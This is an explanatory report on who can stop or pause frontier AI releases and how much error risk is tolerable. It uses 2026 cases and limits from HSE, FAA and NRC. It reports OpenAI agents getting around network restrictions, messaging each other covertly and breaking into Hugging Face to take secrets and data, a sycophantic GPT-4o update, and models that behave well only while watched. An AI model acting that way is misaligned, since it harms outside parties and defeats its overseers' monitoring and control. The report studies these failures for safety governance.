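# Error tolerance and the authority to stop or pause frontier AI releases

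## What is decided when a frontier model is released, and what can be stopped?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts. Releasing a model means making it available outside the company, to selected users or to everyone.

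Before a release, someone has to decide whether the model is safe enough to release, and on what terms. A company can open access gradually, admit only approved users, or keep the model on its own servers and let customers send requests to it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists three remaining options if the risk still looks too high once safeguards are in place: add more safeguards, halt the release, or recall a model already on the market. Stop authority is the recognised power to order a halt, not just advise one. In 2026, the US government forced a new Anthropic model off the market three days after its launch, and OpenAI twice paused the training of its own models.

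### From training run to public launch

The first stage a company can stop is training, in which computers repeatedly adjust the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, as the model processes examples. The company can halt training, keep the weights as they stand and continue later. A hold is a short halt that lasts until someone has answered a stated question, and a pause is a longer halt with conditions for resuming. In August 2026 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quoted an interview with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to the interview, OpenAI had paused training of a model called Astra for two weeks and then resumed it, while a larger run was still paused, awaiting new safeguards. In late September OpenAI paused training of its latest models again, and OpenAI itself judges when the condition for resuming is met. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest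 models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the condition was that OpenAI be "confident that we have additional safeguards".

Next, staff and outside specialists test the model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, and try to get past its safeguards. Stopping at this stage usually means delaying the launch. But testing involves running the model, often with access to tools, so sometimes the testing has to stop too. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the September pause covered training, evaluation and all tool use by OpenAI's most capable models. Good test results are also weaker evidence than they seem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that performance before release does not reliably predict real-world risk, which it calls an "evaluation gap",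 and that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

The next stage is internal deployment, which most outsiders never see. The company's own staff use the model for programming, research or security, often well before the public hears of it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April. OpenAI kept GPT-4 internal for roughly six months before releasing it.

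A model can be dangerous without being released. An internal model may have access to the company's code, training systems, security controls and even model weights, and some employees use versions without the usual safety filters. If the model runs as an agent, with software that lets it take actions as well as write text, its mistakes can affect systems outside the company. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents in an internal test had broken into another company's systems. Yet internal use gets the least outside scrutiny. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation (2026)* argues that it lacks the accountability of a public launch, after which visible problems bring pressure to fix them. Ziosi and colleagues add that far less is known about how companies decide on internal use than on release.

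Holding the launch does nothing about any of this, because the model goes on working inside the company unless the order also covers internal use. Stopping internal use means taking the model offline or shutting down the agents that run on it. OpenAI took a misaligned internal model offline for a time, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt running systems, points out that a model asked to send an email produces only a request, and an ordinary program with access to the email account sends it. Someone can stop that program by revoking its passwords, closing the account or cutting the connection, whatever the model writes next. But an agent may work through several programs and outside services, and stopping one can leave the rest running.

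Limited access usually follows. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to a small set of cybersecurity partners and did not plan to sell it generally. A company can stop at this stage by refusing to give more users access, or by closing existing accounts. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic made two release decisions about the same underlying model. It released Claude Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, to the general public, and gave Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer, only to trusted partners.

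### Stopping a model that people already use

A model keeps changing after launch. The company updates it, connects it to new tools and raises the number of requests a customer may send, and each change can add risk that the original tests did not cover. Outside developers also find ways to make it more capable. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) therefore argued in *Deployment Corrections* that companies should prepare a range of partial stops in advance. The final column below shows what each stop leaves in place.

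| Kind of correction | What the company does | What users still have |
|---|---|---|
| User restrictions | Blocks particular people or groups, or admits only approved ones | Full service for everyone else |
| Frequency limits | Caps the number of requests, users or applications | The same model, more slowly or for fewer people |
| Capability limits | Filters outputs, limits independent action, withdraws customers' ability to retrain the model | A weaker model |
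| Use restrictions | Bars high-stakes uses, or cuts off tools such as web browsing | The model for other purposes |
| Shutdown | Withdraws the model, powers off its hardware, deletes it, or bars its return until an independent review | Nothing, or an earlier model |

A rollback, which means withdrawing a model and restoring an earlier one, becomes more disruptive as time passes. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, when hardly anyone had built anything on either. Once hospitals, banks or energy companies depend on a model, shutting it down can do harm, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend arranging substitutes for such customers beforehand.

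None of these corrections works if the company has published the weights, because anyone can then download the model and run it on their own machines. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls such a release one-directional, since a company can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw weights it has already published. The company can take down its own download page, but it cannot delete or change the copies people already have. Users can remove the safeguards through further training and share the altered version, and a corrected version helps only those who choose to install it.

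Tse and colleagues conclude that a developer should set off the alarm at a lower level of dangerous ability before it publishes a model's weights, because it gives up its later controls by publishing. They do not conclude that developers should keep weights private. Publication lets outsiders inspect a model, adapt it and keep sensitive data on their own systems, and the largest models need so much computing power that the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-funded groups. Theft of the weights also removes the developer's controls, without any decision to release, which is another reason to look at internal deployment.

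### To warn, to recommend, to delay, to forbid

People who "have a say" over a release may hold very different powers. The simplest way to tell these powers apart is to ask what happens when the people who want to launch disagree with the person who holds the power.

A tester who can only *warn* cannot stop or delay the launch, and may at most tell the public. A body with the power to *recommend* gives a formal opinion, which management may have to read and perhaps answer in writing, but management can then launch anyway. The power to *delay* makes management wait, for a fixed time or until it has answered a question, but management still makes the final choice. Only the power to *forbid* can keep a model off the market, or take it off, against the wishes of those who want it there. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) makes the same distinction, arguing that recommending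 a stop, requesting a delay and publishing concerns all fall short of control, and that outsiders can do no more than this in most AI companies.

Two episodes from June 2026 show how easily these powers can be confused. On 12 June the government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic thought the order was mistaken but obeyed it. This was a power to forbid, though it came from export-control law and not from any law about AI releases. Later that month OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 because the government had asked it to. Perez found that this delay rested on voluntary agreements, so OpenAI was following a request, under protest, even though from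 outside it looks as if the government used a power to delay. OpenAI may not have felt free to refuse, however, two weeks after a rival had lost its newest models overnight.

It also matters when a power can be used. Someone who has the authority to forbid a release only after it has happened has real power over a model on the company's servers, but almost none over a model whose weights have been published.

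### Authority to stop and ability to stop

Stopping an AI system takes both a decision and the ability to carry it out, and either can be missing. Rosenbacke and colleagues call these institutional and technical control. Institutional control means that identifiable people have the information, independence, time and authority to decide on a stop, and technical control means that the system can in fact be stopped.

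In the Fable case the government had the authority, but Anthropic had no way to apply the order only to foreigners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality as people logged in, so it shut off access for everybody. The shutdown was not instant. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received the directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time. The software developer Willison (2026) had a script sending the model a greeting about once a minute, and it got its last answer shortly before 9:59 pm. After that it got an error message that pointed users to an older model, Opus 4.8. At least one customer therefore still had access more than four hours after the order, though we can't tell from one user's log when everyone else lost it.

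OpenAI had the opposite problem on 20 September, when staff were able to stop a training run but had no clear understanding that they should. The run should have halted automatically after an agent got round a restriction. It did not, and staff were then unsure whether it ought to have stopped. Someone halted it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer had acknowledged the alert, Business Standard reported, and OpenAI later decided never to resume training that model.

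It can also be dangerous when people without the authority to stop a system are able to do so. Perez describes a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed their display name to match the owner's.

Perez also looked for the pattern in some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, which two language models from different companies coded independently under rules fixed in advance. In roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents that Perez kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible in principle, the reason it didn't happen depended on the type of harm. With deepfakes, fraud or biased scoring, somebody could have intervened, but mostly nobody clearly had the authority to. With vehicles, robots and agents, the technical means were mostly missing. These are reported incidents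 involving AI of every kind, so the 80 per cent is not a rate for frontier models. The difference between types of harm is the more useful result, because it suggests that a company which builds a better off-switch may still not have decided who should press it. Perez found no frontier developer whose safety framework provides for halting a model already running.

### False alarms and missed dangers

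Whoever has the power to stop a release can make two kinds of mistake. They can stop a release that would have been safe enough (a false alarm) or allow one they should have stopped (a missed danger).

Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other, as Fable 5's safeguards show on a small scale. Anthropic runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each request and block those that seem to seek help with a cyberattack. Many requests are ambiguous, since a programmer trying to find and fix a flaw asks much the same questions as an attacker. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, and it made this safety margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Fewer harmful requests got through, but more innocent users were refused. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past the safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that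 blocks their technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also interrupts ordinary coding work more often.

A company that delays a launch at the first doubtful test result will hold back some safe models, while one that waits for proof of danger will release some dangerous ones. Better tests can reduce both errors, but with the tests it has, a company can make one error less often only by making the other more often.

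A classifier handles so many requests that its makers can count its mistakes, but frontier launches are few, and no one can observe what a withheld model would have done. This makes it hard to judge whether the June suspension was a mistake. Anthropic reported that several weaker models, some from other companies, could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's demonstration, which points to a false alarm. But Anthropic was an interested party, and the government gave no details of its concern in its letter. Most customers lost nearly three weeks of access before the service came back on 1 July. If the safeguards had failed, a later order could have shut off the model but could not have undone attacks that users had already made with it.

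## Which errors can be recovered from, and which cannot?

An error is recoverable if people can repair it before its harm becomes permanent. Recovery has four steps: detecting the error, containing it so that the harm stops growing, reversing the damage, and compensating anyone still left with a loss. A bank that charges a customer twice can do all four in an afternoon. A surgeon who removes the wrong kidney may discover the mistake within the hour, and the hospital may pay compensation for decades, but the patient doesn't get the kidney back.

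The difference between the two is a matter of time. An error is recoverable only if

time to detect + time to contain + time to reverse < time until the harm becomes permanent.

Compensation does not count as recovery because a payment does not undo the harm. It also requires a living victim and a responsible party who can afford to pay, so it does not help with the worst outcomes.

Being able to withdraw a model within an hour does little good if the company takes two months to notice the problem. One mistake can also do several kinds of harm, each with its own deadline. After a data theft, the owner can make a stolen password useless by changing it, but cannot undo the theft of a document. Rosenbacke and colleagues include a similar time limit in their definition of control, which counts a power to intervene only while intervention can still change the outcome. They add that someone must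 therefore be able to prevent an irreversible decision beforehand.

### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an updated version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished by the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

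OpenAI traced the problem to how it had trained the update. In this kind of training, the company scores a model's answers and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For this update, it had added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this score probably favoured flattery. The update also contained other changes, each of which had looked like an improvement when staff tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the influence of its main score, which had been limiting flattery.

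Most of the evidence before the launch was favourable. The automated tests looked fine, and so did an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. It also asks experienced staff to spend time talking to each new model, and some of them said that this one "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and none of them explicitly named flattery as the problem. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' unease against the favourable results. It decided to launch, and later described this as "the wrong call".

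OpenAI's A/B test results were weaker evidence than they seemed. The tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that flatters people will do well on them. The same kind of signal had probably helped to cause the flattery.

Recovery was quick, with the full rollback complete about five days after the first user was affected. Staff watched the early reactions for two days and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night they reduced the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

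OpenAI could recover from this error, but some users may not have been able to. Anyone who had left a job or ended a friendship with the model's encouragement could not undo that by talking to the older version, and OpenAI's account doesn't estimate how many people did so. The company changed its rules, committing to block launches over behavioural problems even when the only evidence is a proxy measurement or a tester's judgement, and to try some updates on volunteers first.

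### Two months from first sign to understanding

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and OpenAI was slow to realise what they were doing. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in May 2026 the company began training several research models that it did not plan to release. It had cut off many of the agents in these runs from the internet and from one another. On 12 May an agent left a message for other agents, and on 26 May an agent reached the internet. An internal team noticed both kinds of behaviour before the end of the month, but the people who later led the security response did not know about the messages or understand what they meant.

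A second chance came on 27 June, when a security tool raised an alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the on-call staff traced the activity to the agents and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. A week later, an internal service failed because the agents had overloaded it. The security team opened an incident, closed the security gaps it knew of, rebuilt the service by 8 July and allowed the cybersecurity evaluations to resume. This work fixed the outage but did not contain the agents, which were back on the internet the same day.

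Over the following days, they got into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud provider, and then into Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys.

Hugging Face found the intrusion first and made it public on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day without realising that the agents were its own. On 19 July an alert at OpenAI led to a proper investigation, and staff began stopping the evaluations. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some access credentials it had found during the investigation. OpenAI realised that the two companies were looking at the same incident only when Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline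 of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI made this connection 55 days after an agent first reached the internet and 69 days after the first message.

| Step | GPT-4o update, 2025 | OpenAI's agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Three days after the first users received it | 55 days from the first internet access to an understanding of the incident |
| Contain | Within hours, through new instructions to the model | A failed attempt in early July, then a stop to the evaluations from 19 July |
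| Reverse | About 24 hours | Companies cancelled the exposed credentials but could not undo the copying of private data |

The published dates may be incomplete. *AI 185 preference cascade*, a weekly review of AI news, mentions an earlier "Wiki Incident" that OpenAI chose not to disclose and that changes how one should read the timeline.

Some of the harm could be reversed, because a password stops working once it is cancelled. But agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, also copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. That harm can't be reversed, because nobody can be sure who downloaded the data before it was removed. OpenAI says that its own customers' data and its products were unaffected. The outcome was fairly mild, but OpenAI's speed contributed little to that. If the agents had done something that became permanent within a day, OpenAI would have found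 out weeks too late.

OpenAI might have detected the problem sooner if it had run its monitoring software on these evaluations. The software looks for signs of misconduct in a model's chain of thought, the notes a model writes while working on a problem. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had already improved the software with this incident in mind. An alert also would not guarantee that staff stopped the evaluation, since they received one on 27 June and let it continue.

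OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Previously, staff needed a reason to stop. The new rule shortens the time to contain an incident because nobody has to understand it first. Staff were still slow to halt the training run of 20 September, less than a month after OpenAI published the rule, though OpenAI may not have put the alert for that run in the most severe class.

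### The case for learning by release

OpenAI's general approach, which it calls iterative deployment, is to release systems one after another, watch how people use them, and strengthen the safeguards when problems appear. Sam Altman defended this in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), arguing that nobody can work out in a laboratory everything a powerful system will do. He also argued that releasing gradually stronger systems gives the public, governments and the company time to adapt, which a sudden release of a much stronger system would not. On this view, a company that holds its models back for years will face more unexpected behavior at once when it releases them.

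The GPT-4o update is a fair example of what developers can learn by releasing a model. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy because it had not yet seen how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Millions of users exposed the update's sycophancy within a weekend. OpenAI concluded that its tests would never catch everything and that real use helps it spot subtler faults. But some testers had sensed the problem before release, and a trial with a few thousand volunteers might have revealed it while affecting far fewer people.

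The best-known general argument for trial and error comes from the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, whose book *Searching for Safety* (1988) dealt with chemicals, nuclear power and medicine. Wildavsky opposed a rule he called "trial without error", under which nobody may try a new thing until they have shown that it will do no harm. He argued that nobody can show this about anything really new, because people have to try it to find out. The rule therefore blocks useful things as well as dangerous ones, and often the same thing is both. A vaccine, for example, injures a few people and protects many more, so a regulator who forbids it prevents some visible injuries but causes deaths that no one will trace back to the decision.

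Wildavsky distinguished two ways of becoming safer. Anticipation means predicting a danger and preventing it. Resilience means being able to cope with dangers after they appear, which takes money, spare capacity and practice. Wildavsky accepted that anticipation works better against a danger that is likely and well understood. But most dangers of a new technology are neither, and a society that spends its resources guarding against imagined dangers has less left for those that occur. Small, varied trials let people find mistakes while the mistakes are still small.

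This argument depends on the mistakes being small at first, which Wildavsky knew critics disputed. The book quotes the philosopher Robert Goodin, who objected in a 1980 article on nuclear power that trial and error makes sense only where errors are minor and people can recognise and correct them promptly. His conditions are close to the time test above. Learning by release is a good policy for recoverable errors, and Wildavsky's case is strongest where someone can show that the errors will be recoverable.

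### When a second try may not come

David Robinson thinks that AI companies can no longer show this. Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, helped draft its framework for handling dangerous capabilities, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. In October 2026, Robinson resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", in which Robinson writes that "the time for trial and error is over" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*).

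In a radio interview carried in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), Robinson said that iterative deployment had worked well for chatbots. A person usually decides what to do with a chatbot's answer, whereas an agent's mistakes take effect before anybody has read them. The method also "guarantees periodic failures", as Robinson wrote in the essay quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*, because a company that learns from failures needs some to learn from. Each failure can do more damage as models grow more capable. Robinson's example, quoted by Financial Express, is a team of rogue agents that never needs sleep and holds a hospital's computers to ransom.

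Robinson wants AI companies to run like nuclear power stations or busy airports, with several independent layers of protection, so that one tired mechanic ticking the wrong box cannot cause a crash. Robinson writes that the companies don't know how to do this, but people in those industries do. Robinson also asks for new science, because existing tests can't guarantee that a model will keep behaving well after release. The nuclear comparison may even be too mild, since Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports Robinson's view that a major loss of control over AI would do far more harm than a single meltdown.

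OpenAI replied that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back "when we need to slow down". A spokesperson added that the company was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*. The reply has some support, since in the same week OpenAI dropped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests. But a company can hold back only the models it knows are dangerous. Robinson worried about failures that nobody sees coming, and in June OpenAI's staff looked at a real danger and judged that it did not call for a stop. Better monitoring would help, but a general promise to slow down when necessary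 would not, because it relies on the same judgement.

Robinson's main example also has a weakness. The agents broke into Hugging Face during internal tests, and OpenAI had never intended to release the model chiefly responsible, so the incident is weak evidence about whether releasing models is a good way to learn. If anything, OpenAI's public products were better protected, because it had deliberately run the tests with fewer safeguards to see what the models could do. When it later tested the models with the instructions and software that surround them in ChatGPT, their tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons. The incident does support Robinson's wider point that trial and error has become riskier, since even testing before release harmed outsiders.

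Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had gone further in *AGI Ruin* (2022), which concerns AI systems capable enough to kill everyone or take lasting control if their aims conflict with ours. He argues that engineers can experiment on weaker systems because they survive the failures and can learn from them. Eventually, however, they will run a system strong enough to do irreparable harm. Their methods for controlling it must work the first time, because nobody will be in a position to correct a failure. A method that worked on weaker systems may also fail on this one because it is stronger. For example, the system may understand that it is being watched and behave well until it no longer has to.

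In terms of the four steps, Yudkowsky is describing an error whose harm becomes permanent before anyone has finished detecting it, so practicing rollback doesn't help.

People who reject this conclusion mostly doubt that there is a sharp step from the last harmless system to the first deadly one. Few deny that such an error would be final. If abilities grow gradually, early failures should be smaller versions of later ones, and engineers can correct their methods as systems become more capable. Financial Express notes that critics also call the recent warnings about extinction unscientific because nobody can verify or disprove them. That is a fair objection to a precise probability, but it applies equally to the assurance that a survivable version of every failure will happen first.

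The events of summer 2026 give some support to each side. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot", which is what believers in gradual progress expect. People survived the agents' failure, studied it and partly corrected it. But the early signs went unheeded for weeks, and a warning only helps an organisation that recognises it. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the UN's scientific panel on AI was similarly cautious, finding that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people could keep control of more capable systems.

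### What waiting is worth

Economists studied a version of this problem in the 1970s, when they asked whether to develop a natural area or preserve it. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher pointed out in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that people can still dam a valley next year if they preserve it now, but they can't get it back once they build the dam. If they expect to learn more in the meantime about what the valley is worth, preserving it has extra value beyond its ordinary benefits, because they can use what they learn. Claude Henry showed independently in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974) that planners choose the irreversible option too often when they replace an uncertain future with its average and forget that they will know more later.

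The case for waiting holds even for a decision-maker who cares only about the average result. It requires that waiting brings useful information and that the decision to wait can itself be undone.

Suppose that releasing a model brings a gain of 100, in arbitrary units, and that the model has a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model causes harm of 3,000. The company can also wait and run more tests. Waiting causes a loss of 10, and the tests catch 80 per cent of dangerous models and never flag a safe one.

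If the company releases now, it gains 100 and runs a 5 per cent risk of losing 3,000, which is an average loss of 150. The release is therefore worth 100 − 150 = −50.

Five out of every 100 such models are dangerous. If the company waits, the tests catch four of them and it releases the other 96 models. The average gain is 96 per model. One of the released models still does harm, which reduces the average by 30, and the delay reduces it by another 10. Waiting is worth 96 − 30 − 10 = 56.

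The harm might instead be 200 if the company can detect trouble and roll the model back within days. Releasing now would then be worth 100 − 10 = 90, and waiting would be worth 96 − 2 − 10 = 84.

| Harm from a dangerous release | Release now | Wait and test | Never release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | −50 | 56 | 0 |
| 200 | 90 | 84 | 0 |

The company should wait if the harm is above 350 and go ahead if it is below; at 350 the two options are equally good. With a harm of 200, even perfect tests would not justify the delay, since waiting would then be worth 85. With a harm of 3,000, tests that caught only 7 per cent of dangerous models would justify it. The company should therefore run even poor tests when an error would be permanent, but should not delay for even excellent ones when it could easily fix the error.

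A company moves from one row to the other by making errors easier to recover from. If faster detection and a rehearsed rollback reduce the harm from 3,000 to 200, the company should release a model it would otherwise have held back, even though the risk is still 5 per cent. However, the company would need to know, not just believe, that these measures work. OpenAI's staff presumably believed in June that they could recognise a dangerous incident.

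The calculation is much simpler than any real decision. It adds up everyone's gains and losses, but the people who decide may bear only some of them. A company that expects to bear a tenth of the harm counts a loss of 300 instead of 3,000. For that company, releasing now is worth 85 and waiting is worth 83, so it releases the model now, even though doing so is worth −50 to society as a whole.

No one knows the true values of the 5 per cent and 80 per cent figures either. A model that recognises a test and behaves well during it would lower the share of dangers caught, possibly without the testers noticing. Real tests also raise false alarms. If they wrongly stopped one safe model in five, waiting would be worth 37 instead of 56 in the high-harm case, which is still far better than releasing. Averaging also treats a catastrophe as a large loss that can be weighed against gains. Someone who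 thinks a release might kill everyone may refuse to assign the harm a value and instead set a limit on its probability, as regulators of some other hazardous industries do.

Wildavsky would object that the example leaves out what a company learns by releasing, which may make its next ten models safer. That would favour the early release, but only where people can survive the error and study it. Delay also causes losses beyond the fixed 10. If a model would help hospitals or people who defend computer networks, some of the losses from waiting are permanent too. A competitor may also release something worse in the meantime.

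The example also assumes that a model does no harm while the company waits, but in July 2026 the tests themselves caused the damage. A company that delays a launch to run more tests has to account for the risk of running them.

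## How much risk of failure is acceptable, and who sets the limit?

Every company that releases a model accepts some chance of failure, whether or not it has written down how much. Error tolerance is the number and severity of errors that a decision-maker accepts before acting differently. Regulators of factories, airliners and nuclear reactors have put theirs in writing, usually by naming a kind of harm and how often they will accept it.

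### Limits for factories, airliners and reactors

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sorts risks into three bands. Its 2001 publication *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* expresses the boundaries between them as an individual's annual risk of death.

| Yearly risk of death | How HSE treats it |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Unacceptable whatever the benefits, except in rare cases |
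| Between those limits and 1 in a million | Tolerable for the sake of the benefits, if the risk is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable, and HSE does not usually ask for more |

In a 1949 coal-mining case, the Court of Appeal explained what "reasonably practicable" means. An owner weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a precaution only if these are grossly out of proportion to the risk. A precaution can therefore be compulsory even if it costs more than its benefits are worth in money. According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, £1 million is obviously too much to spend to spare five employees bruised knees, but obviously not too much to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people. For a new technology without settled good practice, HSE expects employers to follow whatever good practice does apply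 and then ask what more they could do.

This duty matters more in practice than the upper limits, which HSE admits "rarely bite". Construction workers' yearly risk of death in 1999–2000 was about 1 in 21,000, far below the limit for workers. In June 2025 HSE was reviewing its inspectors' guidelines on the duty, but had no plans to change the principles behind the bands.

A limit on each person's risk does not address accidents that kill many people at once. HSE therefore also proposes that the risk from a major industrial site is intolerable if an accident killing 50 or more people has more than a 1 in 5,000 chance of happening each year. This figure came from a political decision about the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living nearby, and ministers judged that the risk was just tolerable after improvements.

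A widely used AI model would need a limit on total deaths as well as on each person's risk. If a model exposed each of the world's 8 billion people to a one-in-a-million risk of death every year, about 8,000 people would die each year, even though each person's risk would be on the edge of HSE's lowest band.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limits how often failures may occur per flight hour in *AC 25.1309-1B*, its guidance on the safety of airliner systems. A failure that might injure passengers may happen at most about once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit is about once in 10 million hours for a failure that could kill or seriously injure a few people, and about once in a billion hours for a catastrophic failure, which kills several people and usually destroys the aircraft.

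The one-in-a-billion figure rests partly on a guess. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency explains in its guidance that serious accidents were happening about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Officials wanted new designs to do no worse, which meant at most one accident caused by aircraft systems per 10 million hours. They then arbitrarily assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them, which limited each to one in a billion flight hours.

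The FAA does not accept a calculated one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure as sufficient on its own. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may be able to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. A manufacturer also cannot rely on the calculation if experience shows that the failure does happen.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) judges the risk from reactors against other risks people face. For an average person near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of death from all other accidents. The plant should also add no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk of dying of cancer from other causes. The commission adopted these goals in 1986 as policy rather than regulation, though they influenced its later decisions. The risk of such deaths is hard to calculate, so its staff usually use a simpler measure,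 a limit of about 1 in 10,000 a year on the chance of damage to a reactor's core.

### A budget for small failures

*Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), by Betsy Beyer, Chris Jones and colleagues at Google, describes how software engineers use an "error budget" to decide when releases must stop. The managers of an online service choose a target, such as working 99.9 per cent of the time, and the other 0.1 per cent is the error budget. This allows about 43 minutes of downtime in thirty days. Developers may release new versions as long as some of the budget is left. Once they have used it up, they may release only urgent repairs until the service is meeting its target again.

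The budget settles a long-standing disagreement between developers, who want to release new features, and the staff who keep the service running, who know that many outages follow a change. Without an agreed number, the more persuasive or more senior side tends to win. The budget means nobody has to argue for a freeze, and it gives developers a reason to be careful now so that they can still release later.

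Outages suit this treatment because they are common enough to count, and most of the harm ends when service returns. Ten outages of four minutes are roughly as bad as one of 40 minutes, so it makes sense to add them up. A freeze also comes early enough to help, since most of the outages it could prevent have not happened yet.

A single disaster has none of these features. Suppose a company allowed itself one AI-assisted epidemic per thousand releases. Its budget would look untouched until the day of the epidemic. The freeze on releases would come only afterwards, and no later run of good months could make up for the harm.

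Companies could still use error budgets for AI faults that are frequent and repairable, such as refusing harmless requests. They could also budget for near misses by counting how often agents get round a restriction and halting all similar runs after an agreed number. Such a rule might have helped OpenAI in May 2026, when staff noticed agents reaching the internet but nothing obliged anyone to stop. It would not help with a disaster that happens without any near misses first.

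### What 10,000 clean tests can establish

Suppose testers give a model 10,000 tasks and it never fails dangerously. The true failure rate may be zero, or it may be low enough that the testers were lucky. If the model fails on each task with probability p, and the tasks are independent, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask how high p could be before a clean run became less than 5 per cent likely:

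(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). By this rule, a new treatment that has harmed none of its first 100 patients might still harm 3 in every 100.

The final column below applies the rule to a service that handles 100 million tasks a day.

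| Clean tests in a row | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 300 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

These are upper bounds, and the real number may be far lower. Whether 30,000 failures a day would be tolerable depends on how harmful they are. A company could accept that many clumsy answers, but not that many answers giving useful advice to people planning attacks.

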